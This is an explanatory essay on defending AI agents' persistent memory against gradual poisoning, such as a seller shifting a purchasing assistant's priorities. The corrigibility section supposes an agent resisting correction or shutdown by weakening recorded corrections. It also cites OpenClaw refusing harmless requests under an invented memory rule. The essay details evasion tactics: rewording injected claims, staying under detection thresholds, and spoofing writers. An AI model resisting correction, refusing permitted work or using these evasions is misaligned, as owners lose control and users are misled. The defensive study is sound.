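If repetition strengthens a belief, an attacker can repeat. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a system in which each compatible observation strengthens a stored conclusion by a formula called noisy-OR:

**new strength = 1 − (1 − old strength) × (1 − strength of the new evidence)**

Suppose the company clearly states once that it prefers cheap gloves, and this conclusion gets a strength of 0.9. Seven mild remarks favouring durability, each with a strength of 0.3, combine to give a strength of 1 − 0.7⁷ = 0.92, enough to rank durability first. The formula treats every remark as separate evidence, even if one seller wrote all seven.

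Requiring a set number of confirmations before changing a belief helps when both sides get the same number of chances. Suppose a filter accepts 80% of the company's statements and 20% of the seller's, judging each one independently. The table shows the chance of changing the belief when one accepted statement is enough and when two are required.

| Who makes the statements | One needed | Two needed |
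|---|---|---|
| Company, 3 statements | 99% | 90% |
| Seller, 3 statements | 49% | 10% |
| Seller, 10 statements | 89% | 62% |
| Seller, 20 statements | 99% | 93% |

Requiring a second statement affects the company little but cuts the seller's chance from 49% to 10%. However, a seller who makes 20 statements still does better than a company that makes three. A filter would probably treat identical text the same way every time, so the seller would have to vary the wording. In the adaptive test by Hossain and colleagues, rewording raised the share of injected claims that became retrievable from 18.8% to 34.4%.

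An expiry date limits the number of chances, but it favours whoever writes most often. A company that orders gloves once a month might mention a new preference every 30 days, and if CAPTURE quarantined each mention, it would expire before the next one arrived. A seller who publishes every week could repeat a claim before it expired. Changes that the user only hints at are also easily lost, and they made up most of the genuine updates that CAPTURE missed.

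Entrenchment also protects the beliefs an agent acquires first, even if they are false. In the AGM model, the agent simply adds any new sentence that doesn't contradict its existing beliefs. If a seller gives the assistant a view on durability before the company has expressed one, there is no existing belief to overcome, and the company then has to overcome the seller's view. The rule Singh uses to combine reports protects a well-supported falsehood as strongly as a truth. If a trusted tool has repeated a falsehood four times, it takes four equally reliable corrections just to bring the odds back to even.

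Hossain and colleagues warn that a memory can turn a few early observations into a fixed claim about who the user is. Their software doesn't store claims about protected characteristics, and it lets users see, revise and delete every entry.

Keeping the reasons for a belief makes mistakes easier to find. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, observe that a drop in a confidence score from 0.85 to 0.55 doesn't show which facts caused it. They built an agent that forecast the share prices of five large American companies. It kept a permanent log of when each of its rules had helped or hurt, even after retiring the rules that failed. This curation made the forecasts much more accurate, whereas accumulating rules without it made them worse than having no rules at all.

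An assistant can't check a priority against market prices. If it wrongly believes the company values durability above price, it will buy durable gloves, and the fact that they last won't reveal the mistake.

### When the owner wants to correct the agent

A defence that makes an agent's priorities hard to change can also hinder people entitled to change them. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal. The agent judges a proposed change by its present goals, and a future version with different goals will usually do worse by that standard.

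For example, under the purchasing assistant's present price weight of 0.8, each purchase of the expensive product instead of the cheap one scores 0.23 lower (0.59 instead of 0.82). An assistant that chose all its actions to maximise its present score would therefore try to keep the weight at 0.8. It would resist the change whether the seller or the company wanted it, because the loss is the same. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, including agents whose goals refer to their own goals. An assistant whose main aim was to have the priorities its company wants would have a reason to accept the company's correction.

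Making a priority hard to overturn may give an agent a motive to resist correction if it can plan and influence its own memory. For example, it might record a correction in weaker terms or keep a copy of the old notes. Ordinary software that requires two confirmations before a change doesn't carry this risk, because it can't plan. Even a model with no plan to resist correction can apply a stored rule too rigidly, as OpenClaw did when it refused harmless requests because of an invented rule in its memory. If an attacker planted the entrenched priority, the agent ends up protecting it from the owner's corrections.

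*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it is willing to cooperate with correction. Such an agent should at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or report the failure. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

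Soares and colleagues then looked for a goal that would make an agent accept a shutdown button. An agent that expects a score of 10 if it carries on and 4 if someone presses the button has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. If shutting down were worth 12, the agent would have a reason to get the button pressed. Adding 6 to the original 4 makes both outcomes worth 10 and removes both incentives, but the agent then has no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

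In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its models to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present stage of AI development, because imperfect training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values that people need to be able to correct. Claude doesn't have to obey blindly and can disagree openly. The argument for oversight applies even more strongly to priorities in persistent memory, since outsiders may have altered them after training.

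### Making resistance depend on who asks

An agent can resist manipulation and still accept correction if its threshold for changing a belief or priority depends on who is asking. The purchasing assistant could treat outside text, including the seller's, as evidence about suppliers but never let that text change how much weight price gets. An employee could change that weight for one order, and the purchasing manager could change it permanently with a single instruction.

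The belief-revision models don't directly account for who supplied a sentence. In credibility-limited revision, acceptance depends on the sentence alone, so an agent would treat "quality matters more than price" the same way whether a seller or the manager said it. Camargo notes that standard AGM also ignores that someone supplied the information. A designer would have to make the set of credible sentences depend on the source, much as Singh's cap on trust does for factual claims.

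*Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* describes software that could enforce such a rule. The running agent has no permission to write to its persistent memory. It can only propose changes, and a single gate with separate credentials decides whether to save them. A document might therefore convince the model without changing its memory. An owner who controls the gate can also change a priority without the agent's cooperation. Keeping a rejected claim out of memory doesn't by itself stop it from influencing the agent's next step, which the paper treats as a separate failure.

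Relying on authority works only as well as the check on who is speaking. Text that an employee pastes in carries the employee's authority, as does anything sent from a stolen account. People with authority may also disagree, as when a finance manager wants cheap gloves and a site manager wants durable ones. The rule for whose preference wins is then also a priority, and it needs at least as much protection as the price weight.

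The authorised person may also be wrong. A seller who persuades the purchasing manager that quality matters more does not need to deceive the assistant. Because the manager intends the change, it is a genuine update, and an assistant that refused it would be overruling its owner. Permissions also do not solve the problem that Soares and colleagues studied. Permissions control who can edit the memory, but a capable agent with a reason to avoid correction might look for other ways to avoid it.

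The assistant learns most of what it knows about priorities from purchases, complaints and passing remarks that nobody has authorised as instructions. If only an explicit order can change an entrenched priority, the weight the assistant gives to price will go out of date whenever the company changes its habits without announcing it. But if indirect evidence counts too, the seller can influence that weight by supplying some of the evidence.

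## Asking a person to confirm changes

The purchasing manager, unlike the assistant, knows whether the company now cares more about quality. A filter has to infer this from clues that an attacker can imitate, so its errors have a lower bound. Asking the manager gets around that bound by adding information the clues didn't contain. But a question takes up the manager's time, and the answer may be wrong.

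### When a question is worth its cost

Hossain and colleagues work out when asking pays, for a case where half of the contradicting claims are genuine and half are injected. If d is the total variation distance between the two groups, the best filter that never asks is wrong about (1 − d)/2 of the claims. Let κ (kappa) be the cost of a question, on a scale where one wrong decision costs 1, and let ε be the chance of a wrong answer. Asking every time and following the answer beats every such filter when

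$$\kappa + \varepsilon < \frac{1-d}{2}$$

Hossain and colleagues estimated κ at 0.094 by comparing conversations in which the assistant answered at once with ones in which it asked first. The simulated users answered wrongly 8% of the time, so the left side was 0.174, compared with 0.332 for the right side on their matched conversations. They call this comparison illustrative only, because they measured κ as the loss in response usefulness, which may not be on the same scale as wrong decisions about memory.

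An assistant can also ask only when its own chance of error is greater than κ + ε. In the earlier invented table of clues, 25% of genuine updates and 5% of injected claims come through the user's channel and contradict a preference that nothing has confirmed for over 30 days. Accepting such a claim is wrong 5 times in 30, or 16.7% of the time. This is below the 0.174 loss from asking, so the assistant accepts the claim without asking. In the other three rows, its best guess is wrong 38 to 47% of the time, so it asks. The expected loss per claim, including the loss from asking, falls from 0.40 to 0.17. But the assistant now asks about 85% of all contradicting claims, and few users would put up with that for long.

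### How CAPTURE's questions performed

CAPTURE asks far less often, partly because it uses the whole history and partly because about seven in ten events contain no preference. Its gate gives a probability to each of six possible actions and asks the user when the probabilities are too evenly spread. The threshold is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three or four equally likely actions. Hossain and colleagues set it so that CAPTURE would ask in at most one interaction in twelve.

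In the tests, the system asked a question in 7.8% of interactions, or once or twice a day for someone with 20 interactions a day. Of its questions, 79% were about claims that really were ambiguous (precision 0.79), and it asked about 70% of the claims it should have asked about (recall 0.70). Without the questions, adherence to genuine updates fell by 3.6 percentage points and poisoning rose by 5.0 points, from 11.5% to 16.5%.

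The choice of questions matters as well as their number. Hossain and colleagues gave a similar allowance of questions to the simpler memory, which replaces old claims with new ones. Questions came up in 8.1% of interactions, but with a precision of only 0.56 and a recall of 0.47. Poisoning fell from 34.8% to 30.5%, and adherence rose by less than a point.

All these answers came from simulated users. In the replay of 40 real people's conversations, CAPTURE asked a question in 7.1% of interactions, and every answer was correct by design. So neither test measured how accurately a busy person answers. Hossain and colleagues also assumed that an attacker can't corrupt the answer.

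An attacker may be able to keep the system from asking the person at all. In the adaptive test, the simulated attacker chose the wording most likely to make CAPTURE store the claim rather than quarantine it or ask about it. A system that asks only when its confidence is low can be attacked with claims worded to raise that confidence.

### Gradual change and the chance of a catch

Suppose the assistant asks about every change, and a seller plants 20 entries. If an employee has a 10% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the chance of a catch is 1%, all 20 pass 82% of the time. (These catch rates are illustrative, not measured.)

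It is optimistic to assume that the chances of catching each entry are independent. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the first entry will probably see nothing wrong with the next 19, because they are so similar. Suppose one employee in ten would catch every planted entry and the other nine would catch none. The average catch rate is still 10%, but all 20 entries now pass 90% of the time.

Gradual poisoning is also hard for the employee to catch, because a request to lower the weight on price from 0.800 to 0.799 contains no visible mistake. If planted entries look exactly like honest ones, the employee will reject both at the same rate, so a rejection is not evidence of an attack.

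When the employee catches a manipulative entry, discarding only that entry does little good. If the employee catches 10% of the seller's inputs, a seller who needs 300 accepted has to send about 333, and at 1%, about 303. The assistant should instead review everything that came from the same source, including entries the employee has already approved. The seller then risks the whole campaign with each input. Even if the employee catches only 1% of inputs, the chance of getting all 300 through is only 5%, again assuming independence.

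This rule will also trigger reviews of some honest sources. If the employee mistakenly rejects 1% of honest entries, an honest source with 20 entries has an 18% chance of triggering a review. After a rejection, someone should therefore check the combined effect of the source's entries without assuming the source is dishonest.

### How carefully people approve requests

The best measurements of how people review an agent's requests cover actions, such as running a command or deleting a file, rather than changes to memory. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93% and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests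 are probably safe.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

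An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that it allowed. Blocking every command that either the check or the tester rejected would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers added very little. Anthropic was arguing for making this check the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, unlike the entries in a gradual campaign.

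Many people avoid confirmation requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users let its coding agent run any command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which cites Anthropic's data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people grant agents more autonomy as they gain experience.

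People's own accounts are more flattering, but they also suggest that many don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues compare this to habituation, the loss of attention that earlier research found in people who repeatedly see the same security warning.

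They also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a tired user may approve anything. If an employee approved 30 expensive orders without reading them, an assistant that learns priorities from approvals might record that the company doesn't mind high prices.

Fewer confirmation requests don't automatically make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

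| How the agent got permission | Average number of requests | Share of the seven actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model approved some and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, partly, perhaps, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no requests in it, so the people answering were more permissive. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, yet users still approved 46% of them. This could be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, but Yan didn't test for it separately. The sessions were also too short to show the effects of fatigue over weeks.

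Users were most likely to approve actions that looked harmless. When they had to approve each action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A small, plausible change to a preference is more like the phone call, so users may approve it just as readily.

People also can't judge a change if the request leaves out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. "Lower the price weight to 0.52?" has the same fault, and the employee would understand what the change does if the request were "Buy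 the brand that costs more but lasts longer?"

Fatigue undermines the condition for asking, because that condition assumes answers are equally reliable for genuine and injected claims. An employee who always clicks "yes" is right about every genuine claim and wrong about every injected one, so the average of the two error rates is 50%. These answers give the assistant no information, and it would do better to stop asking and rely on its filter.

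### What users can see and delete

Current assistants mostly store memories first and let people inspect them afterward. Microsoft 365 Copilot users can view saved memories in the settings, remove individual entries, or turn the feature off. Claude Code users can open and edit its note files, and ChatGPT users can clear its memory summary.

Microsoft advises users to delete saved memories they don't remember creating and to clear the assistant's memory periodically, particularly after clicking a questionable link. If a recommendation looks suspicious, they can ask the assistant to explain it and give references. In Microsoft's demonstration of a "Summarize with AI" attack, the promoted website appears as a trusted source in the saved memories, so a user who checked them could find it.

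That advice works best for an assistant that saves only what users ask it to save. ChatGPT also saves details that users mention in passing, so an unfamiliar entry may be genuine. Microsoft acknowledges that users may not realise someone has altered their assistant's memory, and may not know how to check.

A person reviewing a list of current memories can also easily miss gradual change. The note "The company values durability and price" looks reasonable to someone who has forgotten that it used to read "Price matters most". To spot the change, they would need to see both versions with their dates.

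### Single entries or the total change

Asking about every write gives the company the most control but also the most work. Even if the employee never tires, the questions can cost more than they save. Suppose lowering the weight on price from 0.8 to 0.5 in 300 steps would cost the company $3,000, an average of $10 per step, and each question takes up $15 of an employee's time. No single step is worth a question, even if the assistant knows that the seller planted it, so an assistant that judges each step separately would never ask. But one question about all 300 steps would clearly be worthwhile.

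The agent can ask for confirmation less often if it asks only about changes to priorities. It can then save an address or a delivery time without asking, but must ask before giving price more or less weight. A false fact, such as a claim that the cheap gloves fail safety inspections, can have the same effect as a changed priority, so the company also has to decide which facts are important enough to confirm.

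A weight that changes with every purchase also needs a threshold. For example, the assistant could ask for confirmation whenever the weight has moved 0.05 from the value someone last confirmed. Alternatively, the company could review the total change at fixed intervals. The table shows how often each design would give the employee a chance to stop the seller before the expensive product starts to win, which happens at a price weight of about 0.53. The last row assumes the earlier cap of 0.001 a day.

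| What the employee reviews | Chances to stop the seller | What the employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 271 | 0.800 → 0.799, then 0.799 → 0.798, and so on |
| Each movement of 0.05 | 5 | 0.80 → 0.75, then 0.75 → 0.70, and so on |
| Total change every 90 days | 3 | 0.80 → 0.71, then 0.80 → 0.62, then 0.80 → 0.53 |

Reviewing the total change asks the least of the employee and shows the most each time. It depends on the rate limit, because without one the seller could finish between two reviews. It also depends on the starting point. If each report showed only the change since the previous review, the employee would see three drops of 0.09, and approving each one would make the next look equally modest. The report should therefore also show an older reviewed value. (How to measure the total change for written notes is a separate problem, which comparison with a fixed reference has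 to solve.)

Some evidence suggests that people review a whole more closely than its parts. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. This may be because a plan shows the intended result and users see fewer plans than individual requests. But users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch attacks. No study covered here compares reviewing individual memory entries with reviewing their combined effect.

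Periodic review also fits what many people already do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52% of respondents said they check an agent's work after it finishes. The reviewer still has to know what the company wants. An employee who sees the weight on price fall from 0.80 to 0.71 may assume that a colleague approved it, or that the assistant learned it from honest purchases. A list of the sources behind the change would help, particularly if most of the change came from one seller's reviews.

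### When the user believes the planted claim

Confirmation works best for preferences, which the user knows directly. Facts are harder to confirm, because the user may have learned them from the same document as the assistant.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an email that falsely says a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and later, when the user asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. In tests with five kinds of agent and four language models, the agents stored planted content about 98% of the time, and it affected later behaviour about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues point out that attackers who work with the company can make such messages more convincing because they know its staff and projects.

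Suppose the assistant had asked, "Has your colleague's address changed?" A user who had read the same email would probably say yes. The user would then have confirmed the claim, but the only evidence for it would still be one false email. If the assistant recorded the user as the source, the claim could gain more authority than the email had.

The condition for asking assumes that, once we know whether a claim is genuine, the user's answer doesn't depend on anything else in the history. That assumption fails when a convincing document misleads both the assistant and the user, so the condition doesn't cover this case.

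We roughly estimate that always asking users to confirm changes stops being worthwhile once they confirm about 40% of planted claims. This assumes that users give the wrong answer on about 8% of genuine changes. It also uses the question cost and filter error that Hossain and colleagues measured, setting aside their caution about the scales. In Yan's study, people who reviewed every action approved 40% of those that nobody had requested. That was a different task, but it suggests that such a rate is plausible.

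The question can help by naming the source: "An email you received on Tuesday says that your colleague's address has changed. Have you confirmed this with them?" For a change of address or bank details, the user can then phone the colleague on a number the company already had, which provides new evidence that rereading the email would not.

To confirm a change to a priority, the assistant should ask someone who can speak for the company. An employee who has just read a persuasive report on glove quality may sincerely confirm that quality matters more than price, without knowing that the purchasing manager still wants the cheapest option.

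## Comparing memory with a fixed reference and undoing damage

If the seller lowers the price weight by 0.001 a day, the most the cap allows, a comparison with yesterday's copy never shows anything unusual. The company can instead compare later versions with a fixed reference, which is a saved, reviewed copy of the memory. If the purchasing manager saved one when the weight was 0.8, and the software raises an alarm at a difference of 0.05, the alarm comes on day 50, long before the expensive product starts to win.

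A daily comparison can still catch sudden changes, such as a new note about an exclusive contract. The agent should not have permission to write to the fixed reference. The manager has to check the reference before saving it, because any false entry in it becomes part of the standard for later comparisons.

### Measuring how far written notes have moved

For notes, there is no number to subtract. Lam and colleagues propose a measure as part of the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework, a design from March 2026:

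$$\text{drift} = 1 - \text{cosine similarity}\big(E(M_T),\, E(K)\big)$$

Here E converts text to an embedding, M_T is the memory after T updates, and K is the reference. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the two embeddings. The similarity is 1 and the drift is 0 when they point the same way, while the similarity is 0 and the drift is 1 when they are at right angles.

Ideally K would be the truth, but nobody has that, so Lam and colleagues suggest using an append-only ledger of everything the agent observed. In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food, and repeated summaries turn this into a love of very spicy food. The ledger still contains the original remark, so the system can periodically correct the notes against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add up to Tε, but a correction every N rewrites limits the error to about Nε plus whatever the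 correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.001, 300 rewrites could add 0.3, while a correction every 30 rewrites would limit the error to about 0.03. Lam and colleagues assume that the corrections work and leave testing the framework to others.

A ledger of observations protects against bad summaries but not bad sources. The ledger also contains the seller's reviews, so notes that summarise them faithfully show little drift. To detect poisoning, the company needs a reference that a person has checked.

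A single distance for the whole memory can also miss the change that matters. Suppose the memory holds 100 notes on unrelated subjects, with embeddings at right angles to one another, and its overall embedding is their average. Replacing "price matters most" with an unrelated sentence produces a drift of 0.01, while adding ten harmless notes about deliveries produces a drift of 0.047. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the replacement would go off constantly because of harmless additions. The drift from the replacement may be even smaller if the new sentence reverses the old one, since sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

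The company could instead compare the few notes that state priorities one by one, or it could compare decisions by giving the assistant the same test purchases with the saved copy and with the current memory, then counting how many choices differ. The tests should include near ties. If one product scores 0.1 lower on price and 0.3 higher on quality than another, the assistant will choose it only when the price weight is below 0.75, so testing that pair would reveal the campaign much earlier than testing the gloves would.

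### The cumulative-sum test

Honest estimates of how much price matters will vary, so one low estimate is weak evidence of manipulation. A manipulation campaign produces low estimates repeatedly. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a quality-control test for this kind of small, persistent shift.

Suppose honest estimates scatter around the reference value of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The test first converts each input to

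$$z = \frac{0.8 - \text{input}}{0.03}$$

so that honest inputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and low inputs give positive values. It then keeps a running total S, which starts at 0:

$$S_{new} = \max(0,\; S_{old} + z - k)$$

The test subtracts a constant k, called the slack, at each step and raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen level h. Here are six inputs with k = 0.25.

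| Input | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.788 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.827 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.767 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.782 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| 0.806 | −0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.761 | 1.3 | 1.80 |

None of these inputs is unusual by itself. The second would have taken the total below zero, so the test resets it to zero. Without that rule, a long run of high inputs could push the total far below zero, and the seller's later manipulation would take longer to detect.

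When nothing has changed, the total falls by 0.25 per input on average and keeps returning to zero. If the inputs shift by half a standard deviation, to an average of 0.785, it rises by 0.25 per input. The usual rule, given by Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, is to set the slack to half the shift one wants to detect. That choice gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

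A standard approximation gives the average number of inputs before an alarm:

$$\text{inputs} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \text{shift} - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

With no shift and h = 8, Δ is −0.25 and b is 9.166, so the average is (97.8 − 4.6 − 1)/0.125, or about 740 inputs between false alarms. With a shift of 0.5, the alarm goes off after about 29 inputs on average.

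A simpler check would raise an alarm whenever a single input is more than three standard deviations below the reference. A check for both high and low inputs raises a false alarm about once in 370 inputs, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, so a check for low inputs alone raises one about once in 740. The table compares this simpler check with the cumulative sum, and includes a second, higher alarm level for the cumulative sum.

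| Shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum, alarm level 8 | Cumulative sum, alarm level 12 | Three-standard-deviation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 740 | 5,700 | 740 |
| 0.1 | 264 | 1,044 | 536 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 173 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 45 | 161 |
| 1 | 11 | 17 | 44 |

At the same false-alarm rate, the cumulative sum detects the shift of 0.5 more than five times as fast. It would also quickly stop the seller's original plan. Each input of 0.7 has a z of 3.33 and adds 3.08 to the total, so if the seller supplies every input, the alarm comes on the third.

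### Staying below the slack

A seller who knows the test will send weaker inputs. Suppose each one is 0.006 (0.2 standard deviations) below the comparison value. This is less than the slack, so if the seller supplies every input, the total stays at zero.

If the test measures every input from the fixed reference of 0.8, the seller gains little, because the inputs are all 0.794 and the price weight settles there. But a designer may prefer to measure from the current weight, because with a fixed reference an honest change of preference triggers alarms until someone updates the reference. Measuring from the current weight lets the seller keep each input 0.006 below the latest value. With a learning rate of 0.01, each input lowers the weight by 0.00006, so after 5,000 inputs the weight is 0.5 and the running total is still zero.

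The company therefore also needs a limit on total distance from the reviewed value, whatever the speed. A limit of 0.05 would stop this campaign after about 833 inputs. The cumulative sum is still needed because it can detect a faster campaign well before the weight has moved that far.

The standard deviation needs protection too. If the software estimates it from incoming data, the seller can first send widely scattered inputs, as the attackers of the Abilene traffic monitor did with chaff. Doubling the estimated standard deviation doubles the slack, measured in units of the price weight.

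The cumulative sum eventually detects a small shift mixed with noise from honest inputs, but the delay depends heavily on the alarm level. Raising the level from 8 to 12 makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer, but it delays detection of the 0.5 shift by only 16 inputs and of the 0.1 shift by about 780.

*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in agents that reuse stored answers. Some memory systems keep a counter for each answer and discard the answer after too many failures. If the counter can't go past its healthy limit, it works exactly like Page's test, with a slack that nobody chose deliberately. Suppose a failure adds 1 and a success subtracts 1, and a change in the facts raises an answer's failure rate from 5% to 25%. The counter then changes by 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per use on average, so it moves away from the alarm level even though the answer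 has become much worse. If a failure adds 7 instead, the average change is +1.

At one false discard per 160,000 uses, the 7-to-1 counter detects the change after 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as the equal-weight counter. At one false discard per 3 million uses, it takes 54 uses and is 13 times as fast. Zhou and colleagues prove that the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms when the shift is large enough for the counter's setting, and with a power of that interval when the shift is too small.

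Zhou and colleagues also tested five language models on questions whose underlying facts changed. Counters modelled on two existing memory systems served 7.0 to 13.5 times as many out-of-date answers as the researchers' own method, which includes the better-weighted test. These tests had no attacker, and the system could check whether an answer was right. A purchase that reflects the wrong priority doesn't register as a failure, so such a counter would not record it.

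### Estimating what each memory did

When an agent acts harmfully after reading several memories, their wording may not show which one was responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves a strange but harmless memory along with a routine-looking one that makes it send payment details to an attacker. The paper's detector, also called DriftGuard, estimates how much each retrieved memory changes what the agent does.

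To collect training data, Pan and colleagues restored the agent's state just before an action and let it continue both with its memories unchanged and with one memory edited by a language model to remove any suspected harmful instruction. They recorded whether the edit changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation or allowed the task to succeed, taking the majority result of three repetitions. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict these four effects from information available before the action. In use, if any predicted probability reaches a threshold, another model rewrites the memory to remove the harmful part.

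With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard found 67%, 73% and 55% of the harmful ones on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5, prompted with examples, found 53%, 56% and 40%. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of memories were harmful, so roughly four in five flagged memories would be false alarms at that threshold. These false alarms matter less than they would in a system that deletes flagged memories, because the rewriting is meant to keep useful content.

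As a defence, DriftGuard reduced attack success from 19.7–77.4% to 3.3–6.2% across three kinds of attack and three other benchmarks, and task success rose in every case. It added 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task, compared with 8.53 seconds and 3,127 tokens for a language model that inspected the memories directly. Replaying the task for each memory would have taken about 20 times as long.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the training covers one memory at a time and leaves out interactions between memories. This is a serious limitation against gradual poisoning, because if either of two false notes is enough to change a purchase, removing just one changes nothing and both look harmless. Similarly, removing one of the seller's 300 inputs would raise the price weight by at most 0.001, which would almost never change a purchase. Gao and colleagues found a similar gap in checks made before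 storage, where individually plausible records did harm together. A language-model judge, one of the defences in their benchmark, is given the new record, its source label and a shortened summary of the existing memory, but none of the later requests that would bring the records together.

### Looking for coordinated entries

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look at the set of memories an agent retrieves together, and at first they ignore the text. Their software calculates three numbers from the records of who wrote each entry, when, and in what context:

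- the share of pairs written close together in time
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
- the largest share of entries with the same context label, such as one session

In one example, an agent retrieves four entries about whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. One writer added three of them within four seconds in a single session, and the fourth comes from an encyclopedia. Three of the six pairs are close in time (0.50), the four entries have two writers (0.50), and three entries share a session (0.75). MemShield combines these into a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.78, and flags the set. If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges each entry separately.

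Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of language model, retrieval method and data set. The judge alone caught 38% of poisoned sets on average. MemShield caught 99% with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge, and the three numbers alone did just as well. MemShield wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean sets. The theoretical limit of about 8.2% on false alarms covers only the judge, and the overall rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. Each combination had only 30 clean sets. How varied the attacks were is also unclear, since the slides list two kinds and the abstract by Deshmukh and Das gives 12.

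The method needs at least two coordinated entries in the set, and an attacker can hide the coordination. Using different writers lowered detection to 73%, spreading the entries out in time lowered it to 87%, and avoiding all three signals lowered it to 47%. A slow campaign already spreads its entries over time, and a seller can publish under several names. When an assistant has a single user, honest entries can look coordinated because most of them have the same writer.

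### Undoing the damage

Once the company has found the seller's inputs, it has to work out what the memory would have contained without them. That requires a log of every write, with the time, the original source, the old and new contents, and any existing memories used to produce the new contents.

The company can't restore the price weight by adding back 0.001 for each of the seller's inputs, because the effect of each input fades as later ones arrive. It has to start from a saved value and apply the later inputs again in order, leaving out the seller's. The log should therefore include inputs that the assistant rejected, since some of them may be honest estimates that should have held the weight up.

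Notes are harder to repair because a false claim may remain in summaries, skills and search indexes after someone deletes the original. Removing everything derived from a bad source requires records of where each item came from, and those records must survive rewriting. In Louck's tests, a defence based on source records withstood false corroboration, but attacks that passed through summaries or trusted tools still succeeded 47% of the time.

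One solution is to record every source the model could see when it wrote a note, whether or not it used that source. Ameur and colleagues did this in their system LinEra, which makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. A later revision of *A Survey on the Security of Long-Term Memory in LLM Agents* (Lin, Li and Chen, 2026) reports how much is lost this way. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of them, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. The company can therefore lose much less memory in later removals by having the model summarise fewer turns at a time.

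Restoring a saved state is simpler, and it works even if the company can't identify every bad entry. But if the campaign began in March and the company discovers it in October, restoring the March copy also discards seven months of legitimate addresses, prices and complaints. Replaying the log without the seller's known entries recovers some of this, but it may bring back entries nobody has recognised as the seller's. An old copy may also contain information that someone has since asked the company to delete, or permissions the company has since withdrawn, so the company has to apply current deletions and permissions to the restored version. Restoring the memory also doesn't cancel orders the assistant has already placed.

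Researchers have paid little attention to this. In the original April 2026 version of the survey, Lin and colleagues counted roughly 70 works on memory security. About 55% concerned writing and retrieval. Only about 5%, or three or four works, concerned forgetting and rollback, and storage had a similarly small share. None of the systems they examined checked whether deleted information was really gone.

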